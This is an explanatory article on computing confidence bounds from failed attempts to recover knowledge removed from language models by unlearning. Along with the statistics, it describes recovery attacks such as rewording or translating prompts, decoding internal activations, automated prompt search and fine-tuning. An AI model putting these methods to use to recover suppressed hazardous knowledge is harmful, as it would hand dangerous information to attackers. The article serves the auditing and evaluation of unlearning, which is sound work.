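# Confidence bounds from failed attempts to recover unlearned knowledge

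## Unlearned models and what a run of failed attacks can show

Machine unlearning changes a trained language model so that it no longer shows some particular knowledge. An auditor can check the result by attacking the model to try to get the knowledge back. Sometimes every attack fails. One failed attack is weak evidence, but a long run of them is stronger. A simple statistical method can quantify this evidence as an upper bound on how often a single attack of the same kind would succeed.

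Developers want to remove knowledge from models for several reasons. Models memorize private data from their training text, such as medical records, and laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased. A model that can reproduce copyrighted text nearly word for word exposes its developer to lawsuits. Other knowledge is hazardous, such as how to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, argue that how thoroughly a model must forget differs between these cases. It is usually enough for the model to stop producing copyrighted text, but hazardous knowledge has to be removed because a determined attacker will try to recover it.

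The *forget set* is the facts, texts or questions that the developer wants removed from the model. The obvious way to remove them is to retrain the model from scratch on everything else, and researchers treat such a retrained model as the ideal when they judge unlearning. Retraining a model with billions of parameters for every request is far too expensive. It can also be unclear which data to leave out. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fact may come from records that nobody can identify. A convenient forget set can therefore miss some of the documents that taught the model that fact.

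Unlearning is a substitute for retraining that takes less compute. The developer adjusts the finished model's weights (the numbers set during training), often through further training that penalizes correct answers on the forget set while preserving performance elsewhere. Under the strict definition, unlearning succeeds only if the resulting model is statistically the same as one produced by retraining, and Xu and colleagues stress that this means more than "agreement on a finite prompt set". Shankar and colleagues found no family of methods in their review that meets this standard.

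### Suppressed or removed

An unlearned model often withholds an answer that its weights still contain. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a test that can in principle distinguish suppression from removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose the developer had instead trained and then unlearned the model in a world that differed only slightly, where the founding date was 1949. If unlearning removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds (formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero). If unlearning only suppresses the date, the weights still depend on it, and someone who knows where to look can recover it from them.

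There is good evidence that unlearning commonly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a check of 23 unlearned models on a multiple-choice test of 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the answers themselves. Fourteen of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, according to a press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

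### Extraction and relearning

Attempts to recover unlearned knowledge fall into two classes, depending on whether the attacker changes the model.

An *extraction attack* leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker prompts the model or reads its internal states. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a question from a news dataset asks what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The true answer is 2005. One unlearned model answered 2004, which looks like successful forgetting. But the researchers had also trained a small decoder to turn the activity of an earlier layer into text, and it produced 2005, so the correct year was present inside the network.

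In a *relearning attack*, the attacker fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on a small dataset) and then checks whether the forgotten knowledge has come back. Deeb and Roger split a set of unlearned facts into five parts, fine-tuned the model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so that training on four parts would not teach the answers to the fifth. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the fifth part returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning, with every unlearning method they tried. Ordinary chatbot users lack the access this attack needs, but many other people have it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) notes that some companies sell fine-tuning as a service and others publish their models' weights.

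### From failures to a rate

A successful attack shows that the model still held the knowledge, provided the attack did not supply it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on questions about some fictitious authors also raised its accuracy on questions about others. The model was released before any of the questions were written, so it could not have already known about these authors. An auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might well have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

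An auditor learns much less from a failed attack than from a successful one, because the knowledge may be gone or the attack may have been the wrong one. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simple changes, such as rewording a question, could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold. An auditor who used only the original wording would have recorded many failures on a badly unlearned model.

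An attack can also fail by chance. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. Many evaluations use only the one answer that the model builds by taking the most likely word at each step. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) drew many random answers instead and recovered most of the information that had counted as forgotten under such evaluations.

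If luck is involved, it makes sense to ask about the *per-attempt success rate* p, the probability that one attempt of the kind under test recovers the knowledge. An auditor with a *clean record*, meaning n attempts and no success, cannot show that p is zero, but can work out how surprising that record would be for each possible value of p.

If the per-attempt success rate p were 2%, the probability that 300 independent attempts would all fail is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. If p were 1%, that probability would be 4.9%, just under the conventional 5% limit. If p were 0.1%, it would be 74%. So 300 independent failures exclude, at 95% confidence, a per-attempt rate above about 1%, but they don't exclude lower rates. The same multiplication gives the general formula, and Scholten and colleagues use its exact version to bound how often an unlearned model leaks.

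Rates of this size do occur in practice. A team from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested six unlearning methods for *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), using a small model they had first taught facts about fictitious authors. According to a news report by 何 (2026), *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, 72.8% to 84.3% of adversarial attempts succeeded across the methods that adjust the weights, compared with 87.5% with no unlearning. In seven languages other than English, though, the researchers saw only 33 leaks in 1,116 tests, just under 3%. At that rate, an auditor who tried 30 such prompts would have had about a 40% chance of finding no leaks, and a 5% chance after 100 prompts, even though most of the other attacks worked.

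### What 95% confidence promises

The 95% describes the procedure. Suppose many auditors compute bounds this way, each from a fresh set of attempts, with some seeing no successes and others seeing some. Over the long run, at least 95% of their bounds will be at or above the true rate. The rest will be too low because, by chance, those auditors saw fewer successes than expected from the true rate.

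The 95% is a minimum for how often the procedure gives a correct bound across audits, so it does not follow that a particular model with a clean record has a 95% chance of a rate below 1%. As an extreme example, suppose 1,000 auditors each make 300 attempts on a model whose true rate is 1.5%. About 11 auditors will see no success and report a bound of about 1%, which is wrong. The other 989 or so will see at least one success and report bounds above 1.5%, which are correct. The bounds are wrong in only about 1% of audits, well within the 5% that the procedure allows, but those include every audit with a clean record.

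Although the case is artificial, the gap it shows is real. How far to trust a clean record depends partly on how common leaky models were to begin with, and the confidence level does not account for that. An auditor who wants a probability for this particular model has to use a Bayesian method and supply a starting belief. Under either kind of calculation, 300 failures cannot prove that p is exactly zero, because some small positive rate always fits the record.

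### Where the method comes from

Doctors faced this problem long before language models existed. When a new procedure has gone well for all n patients so far, the observed complication rate is zero, but the true risk may be higher. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand addressed these "zero numerators" in a 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their *rule of three* puts the upper 95% limit on the risk at about 3/n after n patients without a complication. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, illustrate the rule with a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without monitors. After 100 such patients and no cardiac arrests, the risk could still be as high as 3%. With 300 patients the limit would be 1%, the same as for the 300 failed attacks.

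Twelve years later, keyhole surgery was booming, and surgeons were publishing series of operations with no deaths or no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected well-known reports on the removal of appendixes and gallbladders, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient life or limb. They applied the rule of three to each report and got upper limits from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, which correspond to series of roughly 750 and 25 patients. With limits as high as 12 in 100, they wrote, calling an operation the method of choice was "premature or even irresponsible". They added that a small series does not make an operation more dangerous. Its limit is high because few patients were observed, just as a short audit gives a high bound because few attacks were tried.

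Engineers who test equipment reliability have the same problem, but they use "failure" differently. They call their data "zero-failure" when no equipment broke. In an audit of an unlearned model, the system breaks when an attack succeeds, so a "failed attempt" is good news for the developer, and a zero-failure test corresponds to an audit with no successful attacks.

The method also assumes that the attempts are independent and share one success rate. Independence means that, given the rate, the outcome of one attempt doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Together, these assumptions make the attempts exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter and later attempts of the same kind should resemble earlier ones. The auditor needs both assumptions to multiply 0.99 by itself 300 times, because independence justifies multiplying the probabilities and the common rate justifies using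 0.99 for every attempt.

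## Deciding what counts as one attempt and one success

A bound of 1% after 300 failures means little until the auditor says what the 300 attempts were. The per-attempt success rate p depends on what an attacker does in one attempt, which population of attempts the auditor sampled, and what the auditor accepts as a recovery, so the same unlearned model can have different values of p.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse). Huang and colleagues reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%. But they took one answer per request for the rival method and 392 for their own, and counted their own as successful if the most promising of the 392 was harmful. If a single answer is harmful only 1% of the time, at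 least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

### Five units an auditor can count

The smallest unit is one sampled answer to a fixed prompt. Scholten and colleagues use it for their leakage bound, where p is the probability that the next answer to that prompt leaks. The only randomness comes from sampling the words, so the attempts are independent and share one rate. But the bound covers only one prompt under one set of sampling settings. The unit also doesn't work for a model that always outputs the most likely next word, since 300 identical answers amount to one attempt.

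A low leak rate per answer can still mean a high leak rate per question. If p is 1% per answer, someone who asks the same question 128 times has a 72% chance of getting at least one leak. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures leakage by the most revealing of k answers to the same question.

Auditors who want to cover more than one wording can generate prompts at random, for example with a program that rewords the questions in the forget set, and count one answer to each prompt as one attempt. Here p is an average over all the prompts the procedure could produce. A rate of 1% could mean that every prompt leaks once in a hundred tries, or that one prompt in a hundred leaks every time. The bound applies to new prompts from the same procedure, but not to prompts that someone writes by hand.

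A benchmark is a finite list of prompts, and sometimes the auditor only wants to know about those prompts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, each prompt either elicits the unlearned knowledge or doesn't, and p is the share that do. An auditor who tries every prompt and grades the answers perfectly knows p exactly and needs no confidence bound. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* similarly says that proving a population free of a disease would require a perfect test on every individual.

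Suppose instead that the auditor tries a random 300 of 1,000 entries and none leaks. If 9 of the 1,000 were leaky, the chance of missing them all would be about 4%, so at 95% confidence at most 8 leak. This bound of 0.8% is slightly lower than the 0.99% for an unlimited population because the auditor has already ruled out 300 entries. The calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which is standard in animal health. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* applies it to a shipment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected.

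The calculation changes if the list stands for a wider set of similar questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The margins of error are wider for the larger population because they include the uncertainty from which questions were picked. An auditor who has tried all 1,000 entries without a leak can say that none of them leaks. For similar questions that aren't on the list, the upper bound on the leak rate is still 0.3%, and that holds only if the list is like a random sample of them.

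An expert attacker reads each answer and adjusts the next prompt instead of working through a list. The whole campaign is therefore one attempt, and p is the probability that a campaign of this kind, with this budget, ends in a recovery. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July paper from the research arm of the security company APIsec, counts a hundred probes by an expert as one trial if each was shaped by the last. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the statistics in their own favor is to count the probes separately.

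One failed campaign would give a bound of about 3% if counted as a hundred attempts, but 95% if counted as one, which is almost no information about the rate. Ten independent failed campaigns would bring the latter bound down to 26%.

One failed campaign can still be good evidence if the expert is good at telling models that retain the knowledge from models that don't. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An auditor has to know both percentages to make this calculation, and finding the success rate against unsafe models requires trying the attack on models known to retain the knowledge.

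Kaur's rule also covers prompts that a program optimizes. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to rewrite attack prompts for each forgotten question and a second to score the answers, and kept the best prompts for the next round. A full search went through 4,220 prompts. If it fails, the auditor should record one failure, not 4,220.

The same experiment shows how much p can vary with the unit. On one unlearned model, none of 400 plain questions leaked. When the researchers drew 1,000 answers per question, 4.75% of the questions leaked at least once, and 22% did after the search. If the 400 plain questions were independent draws, zero leaks would give an upper bound of 0.75%. The higher figures don't contradict that bound, because they are rates per thousand answers and per search. The 22% figure also isn't the rate for an outside attacker, because the program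 that rewrote the prompts could see the hidden answer.

In a relearning attack, one attempt is one fine-tuning run, and p is the probability that a run with randomly chosen data, settings and seed recovers the knowledge. The test after each run may have hundreds of questions, but they all count as part of that one attempt.

### The Claude 2 model card

Published safety results often mix units. When Anthropic launched its chatbot Claude 2 in July 2023, it reported harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 harmful prompts, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* repeated these numbers. Kaur points out that, according to the model card (the technical document that accompanied the launch), Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all.

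The rate per prompt is 4 in 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. This rate is based on five answers to each prompt. Chatbot users receive single answers, so the rate per answer would be more useful to them, but it can't be calculated from the card because Anthropic didn't publish the number of harmful answers. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 of them.

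Even with that number, we couldn't treat the 1,640 answers as independent attempts, because answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. Anthropic noted that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its answers. A single answer can't be harmful more often than a set of five that includes it, so 3.09% is a ceiling for single answers too, but the card gives no basis for a tighter bound on them.

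### What counts as a success

The auditor has to choose the success criterion before the first attempt, because someone who has already read the answers can usually find a reason why a near miss doesn't count. In the stag party example, the unlearned model was one year off. That is a success if the criterion accepts a year either side, but not if it demands the exact year. Each criterion has its own p, and an auditor can infer little about one from a bound on the other.

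Reisizadeh and colleagues list the common criteria for counting an answer as a success. An auditor can measure how many words the answer shares with the reference answer (ROUGE-L), measure how similar the two are in meaning, check whether the answer implies the reference, or ask a language model to judge. Several of these give a score, so the auditor also needs a threshold. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes a sensible way to choose one. The auditor scores some models that have the knowledge and some that lack it, then picks the threshold that classifies them most accurately.

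Measuring word overlap can miss answers that reveal the unlearned knowledge in different words. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, a judge model gave high leakage scores to 27 of 1,280 answers even though those 27 shared few words with the reference. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, but even one real recovery among them would mean that not every attempt failed.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked several models which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, and looked at the most revealing of 64 answers from each. Three unlearned models produced the correct number, 669. So did a model retrained without the forget set, presumably by guessing, since 669 is 666 with the last digit upside down.

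A model that knows nothing will guess right a quarter of the time on a four-option test, so it has only a 0.3% chance of getting 20 questions in a row wrong. An auditor who counts each correct answer as a success will therefore almost always record at least one, however good the unlearning was. Rybak and colleagues gave six unlearned models 100 biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. With plain prompts, the models scored between 21% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

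The solution is to count a whole test as one attempt and to define success as a score that guessing would rarely reach. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 33 or more right over 4% of the time, so almost any record of 300 attempts would include a success by chance. A guesser gets 40 or more right less than 0.1% of the time. However, a model that still knows 10 of the answers and guesses the rest will reach 40 only about one time in 20. A record with no successes at that threshold is therefore evidence against large recoveries, but much weaker evidence against small ones.

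Repeated tries at the same multiple-choice question are even harder to interpret. A model that guesses at random each time will pick the right letter at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. The search by Rybak and colleagues raised one model's score to 93%, but the search program had access to the right letter and could keep adjusting the prompt until the model chose it. It's unclear how much of the 93% came from the model's knowledge unless the same search is also run on a model that never had that knowledge.

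### Correcting for a grader that misses recoveries

Auditors with thousands of answers to read usually have a language model grade them. Scholten and colleagues' bound assumes a perfect grader, but real graders make mistakes. A person can easily catch false alarms by rereading the few answers the grader flagged. Missed recoveries are worse because they look the same as failed attacks in the record.

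Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with imperfect diagnostic tests. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives the chance of a positive result as the infection rate times the share of infected individuals that the test detects, plus the uninfected share times the test's false positive rate. Chouldechova and colleagues apply the same formula to attacks on language models.

Let s be the share of real recoveries that the grader catches, and ignore false alarms for now. An attempt enters the record as a success only if it recovers the knowledge, with probability p, and the grader notices, with probability s. The recorded success rate is therefore s × p. A clean record puts an upper bound U on this recorded rate, so s × p ≤ U, and dividing by s gives

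p ≤ U/s.

After 300 failures, U is 0.994%, and a grader with s = 0.7 raises the bound to U/s = 1.42%. This is roughly the bound that 210 failed attempts would give with a perfect grader. False alarms can only raise the recorded success rate, so U/s still holds if the grader records no successes.

To estimate s, people label a set of answers by hand and count how many of the real recoveries the grader caught. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty of this estimate, which can be considerable, in the final interval. If the grader caught 35 of 50 real recoveries, the estimate is 70%, but the true s could plausibly be as low as 55%. A cautious auditor can split the 5% error level equally between the two unknowns. The 300 failures then give an upper bound of 1.22% on the rate of successes the grader reports. Dividing this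 by the lower bound of 55% for s gives a corrected bound of 2.2%, more than twice the uncorrected figure.

How people choose the answers to label also matters. The judge model in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) agreed with a human on 98 of 100 answers. The researchers had balanced that sample between answers the judge had marked correct and incorrect, and one of the 46 it marked incorrect was correct. If the judge erred at the same rates in a run where it marked only 1% of answers correct, it would catch less than a third of the correct ones. One error in 46 is too little data to take that figure literally, but the example shows why an auditor should estimate s from a sample of real recoveries, not from overall agreement.

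An auditor whose attempts all failed has no recoveries from the unlearned model to label when calibrating the grader, and must get them elsewhere, such as from the model before unlearning. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one calibration between models needs a justification. The justification is doubtful here because the original model will tend to state the answer plainly, while an unlearned one may leak it in fragments, which are harder for graders to recognize.

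*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) has evidence of this from 192 facts that both a judge model and a human graded. The judge's rate of full leaks was 4.1 percentage points lower than the human's, and the gap grew to 11.4 points when partial leaks also counted. The two disagreed on 11.4% of the facts under that looser criterion, so practically every disagreement was a leak the judge missed.

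Dividing by s works only if s is right for the recoveries that this model would produce. Suppose a grader catches every leak in English and none in other languages, and 70% of the labeled leaks were in English. The estimated s is then 0.7. If the unlearned model leaks only in other languages, the true s is zero and the record gives no bound, even with another 3,000 attempts. With only 300 answers, the simplest remedy is to have someone who reads the languages involved check them all. For a longer record, that person can check a random sample of the answers that the grader marked as failures, drawn separately for each language and type of attack.

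## Computing the bound: the rule of three and the exact formula

If n independent attempts share the success rate p, the probability that all of them fail is

(1 − p)^n.

This probability is 1 when p is 0, and it falls steadily as p rises. At some value of p it equals the error level α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. A clean record excludes all higher rates, so this value is the upper bound U:

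(1 − U)^n = α.

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

U = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 300 failures at 95% confidence, 0.05^(1/300) is about 0.99006, so U is 0.994%.

The rule of three comes from taking logarithms instead of roots, which gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln(α). When U is small, ln(1 − U) is very close to −U, and so

U ≈ −ln(α)/n.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the 95% bound is about 3/n. This approximation is always higher than the exact bound U, because −ln(1 − U) equals U + U²/2 + U³/3 + …, which is more than U. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for series of more than 30 patients. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. With one or two attempts, the rule gives a useless bound above 100%.

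The exact formula also works for other confidence levels. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small early trials and applies it to the cancer drug cisplatin, which permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. To show at 90% confidence that the rate with an added protective treatment is below 31%, 7 patients would have to take the treatment with no hearing loss, which gives an upper bound of 28%. The logarithmic approximation gives 33% for 7 patients, so a researcher who relied on it would have recruited an eighth.

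| Failed attempts (n) | Rule of three (3/n) | Exact 95% bound | Exact 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 59 | 5.08% | 4.95% | 7.51% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

Ten times as many failures lower the bound roughly tenfold, and going from 95% to 99% confidence raises it by about half. The last row uses 2,995 because it is the smallest number of failures that brings the 95% bound below 0.1%. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) calculated this number in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* to bound how often software that looks for AI-written text wrongly flags a human author.

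Other kinds of audit use the same formula. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper about tracing supposedly anonymous data back to people, gives the 0.30% bound for an attack that flags none of 1,000 records and never raises false alarms. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) uses a 99% confidence level in its protocol for auditing AI research agents. Its audits ran 96 episodes each, and zero events in 96 episodes gives a bound of 4.68%.

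The bound is an upper limit on the rate rather than an estimate of it, and the true rate may be far lower. Some side effects, for example, never appear in a drug's trials but turn up after it goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance uses 3/n to put such a side effect in a frequency category, which can make it look more common than it is.

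An auditor may end up with fewer usable attempts than planned, for example because a server crashed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that the exact bound still holds when the number of usable attempts is random, as long as the successes among them follow the binomial distribution. An auditor who planned 300 attempts and lost 12 to crashes can therefore set n to 288 and report a bound of 1.03%. But if a content filter had blocked those 12 answers, the auditor couldn't leave them out, because they might be the ones that contained the unlearned knowledge.

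### The general Clopper–Pearson bound

The formula for a clean record is a special case of a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For any number of successes x, their bound is the rate U at which x or fewer successes would occur with probability α. When x is zero, that is the probability that every attempt fails, so the equation is again (1 − U)^n = α.

Statistical software usually computes the bound from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1:

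U = B(1 − α; x + 1, n − x).

Here B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, the value that a draw falls below with probability q.

The Beta distribution arises because each attempt can be modeled as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeding if the number is below p. There are x or fewer successes exactly when the (x + 1)th smallest of the n numbers is at least p, and that number has a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. With no successes, the relevant number is the smallest. It is above U only if all n numbers are, which has probability (1 − U)^n. Setting this equal to α again gives U = 1 − α^(1/n).

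The general version of the formula also gives a bound when an attempt succeeds. One success in 300 attempts raises the 95% bound from 0.99% to 1.57%.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Some papers and programs give a bound of about 3.7/n for a clean record instead of 3/n. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, for instance, use

U = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

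With α at 0.05, −ln(α/2) is 3.69, and 300 failures give an upper bound of 1.22% instead of 0.99%. The bound is higher because α/2 comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% error level equally between its lower and upper limits. An auditor who reports only an upper bound can use the full 5% for it, as Scholten and colleagues point out in their proof.

The 3/n bound keeps its 95% guarantee only if the auditor decides before the first attempt to report only an upper bound. An auditor might instead plan a two-sided interval and switch to the one-sided bound if every attempt fails, since the lower limit is then zero and can't be too high. Suppose this auditor makes 300 attempts and the true rate is 1%. In 4.9% of audits, every attempt fails and the auditor reports an upper bound of 0.994%, slightly below the true rate. In another 1.1%, eight or more attempts succeed and the lower limit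 of the two-sided interval is above 1%. The auditor is therefore wrong about 6% of the time.

It also helps to check whether the software returns a one-sided or two-sided interval by default. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives SciPy code for a Clopper–Pearson interval. The code returns a two-sided interval, so an auditor who copies it will get an upper bound of 1.22% for 300 failures.

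### Why the Wald and Wilson intervals don't suit a clean record

The margin of error in most textbooks is the Wald interval. If p̂ is the observed success rate, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

When p̂ is zero, the expression under the root is also zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. This happens because the formula estimates uncertainty from how much the results vary, and they don't vary when every attempt fails. An auditor who used it would report that the model never leaks, whether 3 attempts had failed or 3,000.

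*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that 299 attempts would all fail about 22% of the time if the true success rate were 0.5%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an emergency medicine paper, notes that researchers who see no adverse events can't use the usual approximations and often report no interval.

The Wald interval is also unreliable in other cases. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calls the common textbook advice on when it is safe "misleading and defective". In simulated tests of language models with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

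Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also proposes Wilson's for testing AI agents. Wilson's method still uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the uncertainty from the rate under consideration instead of the observed rate. For a clean record, the upper limit is the rate U that lies exactly z standard errors above zero:

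U = z × √(U(1 − U)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for U gives

U = z²/(n + z²).

*Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (O'Neill, 2021) gives this result for the two-sided 95% interval, where z² is 3.84, and notes that it resembles the rule of three. For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645 (*Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion*), so z² is 2.71 and the Wilson bound is about 2.7/n, lower than the exact bound of about 3/n.

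For 300 failed attempts, the Wilson upper bound is 0.894%, compared with 0.994% from the exact formula. If the true rate were 0.9%, all 300 attempts would fail in 6.6% of audits, and the Wilson bound would then be below the true rate. A 95% bound should be too low in at most 5% of audits. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021) argue in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that intervals like Wilson's aren't strictly confidence intervals, because for some true rates they are wrong more often than their stated level allows.

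Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the Clopper–Pearson interval is usually wider than it needs to be. They judged the methods by average performance in simulations that drew the true rate uniformly from 0 to 1. That is reasonable for ordinary benchmarks, where a model might get any share of the questions right. But an auditor of an unlearned model cares about rates close to zero, where a method that performs well on average may still fall short.

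When all n attempts fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the smallest that any method can report while guaranteeing 95% coverage for every possible recovery rate. After 300 failures, this bound is 0.994%. Suppose another method reported 0.9% instead. If the true rate were between 0.9% and 0.994%, 300 straight failures would have a probability above 5%, and the method's bound would be too low each time they occurred, so its coverage would fall below 95%. The same argument applies to any n.

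The two-sided Wilson interval doesn't have this problem at 300 failures, because its upper limit is 1.26%, slightly above the exact two-sided limit of 1.22%. The version to avoid is the one-sided 95% interval, which an auditor would be more likely to want.

### A sample from a finite list of prompts

For a random sample from a fixed list of N prompts, each with a fixed answer, the hypergeometric distribution replaces these formulas. If w prompts on the list leak and the auditor tries n of the N, the probability of missing all w is

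C(N − w, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The upper bound is the largest w for which this probability is still at least α.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, compute this bound for 4,096 prompts they used in a study of secrets planted in language models. If an auditor tries 256 of the prompts and finds no leak, up to 46 of the 4,096 could still leak at 95% confidence. The chance of missing every leaking prompt is 5.05% if there are 46 and 4.7% if there are 47.

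A simpler approximation needs only a pocket calculator. Each leaking prompt has a 1 − 256/4,096, or 93.75%, chance of being left out of the sample. The probability that the sample misses all w leaking prompts is therefore roughly 0.9375^w, which falls to 5% when w is about 46.4.

The list's finite size makes little difference here because the auditor has tried only a sixteenth of it. The 46 prompts are 1.12% of the list, close to the 1.16% that the ordinary formula gives for 256 attempts.

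O'Neill separates the rate in the whole list from the rate in the untried part. Inspectors who open cans of food to test them can't sell those cans, so they care about the rate in the unopened ones. After a clean sample, any leaking prompts must be among the 3,840 that the auditor didn't try. If 46 of them leak, the rate among them is 1.20%. This is the right figure for someone who will try the rest of the list.

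To rule out every leak, the auditor has to try almost every prompt on the list. If exactly one of the N prompts leaks, the chance that it is among the n tried is n/N. Feng and Stiller calculate that the auditor would need to try 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to find it with 95% probability.

### Many questions at once

An auditor usually tests a whole forget set, whose questions may leak at different rates. Suppose an audit samples 128 answers to each of 400 questions, and none of the 51,200 answers leaks. The bound the auditor can report depends on whether the claim is about the average question, one particular question or all of them.

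Putting all the answers together gives

1 − 0.05^(1/51,200) = 0.006%.

This calculation treats every answer as if it had the same leak rate, which is surely false. It still gives a valid bound on the average rate over the 400 questions. Call the rates p₁ to p₄₀₀ and their average p̄. If the answers are independent, the logarithm of the probability of a clean record is

128 × [ln(1 − p₁) + … + ln(1 − p₄₀₀)].

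The function ln(1 − p) is concave, so the average of its values at several points is never more than its value at the average point. The sum in brackets is therefore at most 400 × ln(1 − p̄), and the probability of a clean record is at most (1 − p̄)^51,200. If the average rate were above 0.006%, that probability would be below 5%, whatever the individual rates were.

Uneven leak rates can't make the pooled bound too low, because they make a clean record less likely than equal rates with the same average. If two questions each leak 10% of the time and each is asked once, the probability that neither leaks is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one question never leaks and the other leaks 20% of the time, the average rate is still 10%, but the probability is only 80%.

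The pooled bound only weakly constrains any single question. If the auditor picked one question in advance, only the 128 answers to that question count, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/128), or 2.3%, about 400 times the bound for the average.

A claim about all 400 questions is harder, because the auditor has 400 chances to be wrong. Suppose every question leaks 5% of the time. One question has a 0.14% chance of giving 128 clean answers, so there is a 43% chance that at least one of the 400 does. An auditor who then reported 2.3% for that question would be wrong. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of questions:

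1 − (0.05/400)^(1/128) = 6.8%.

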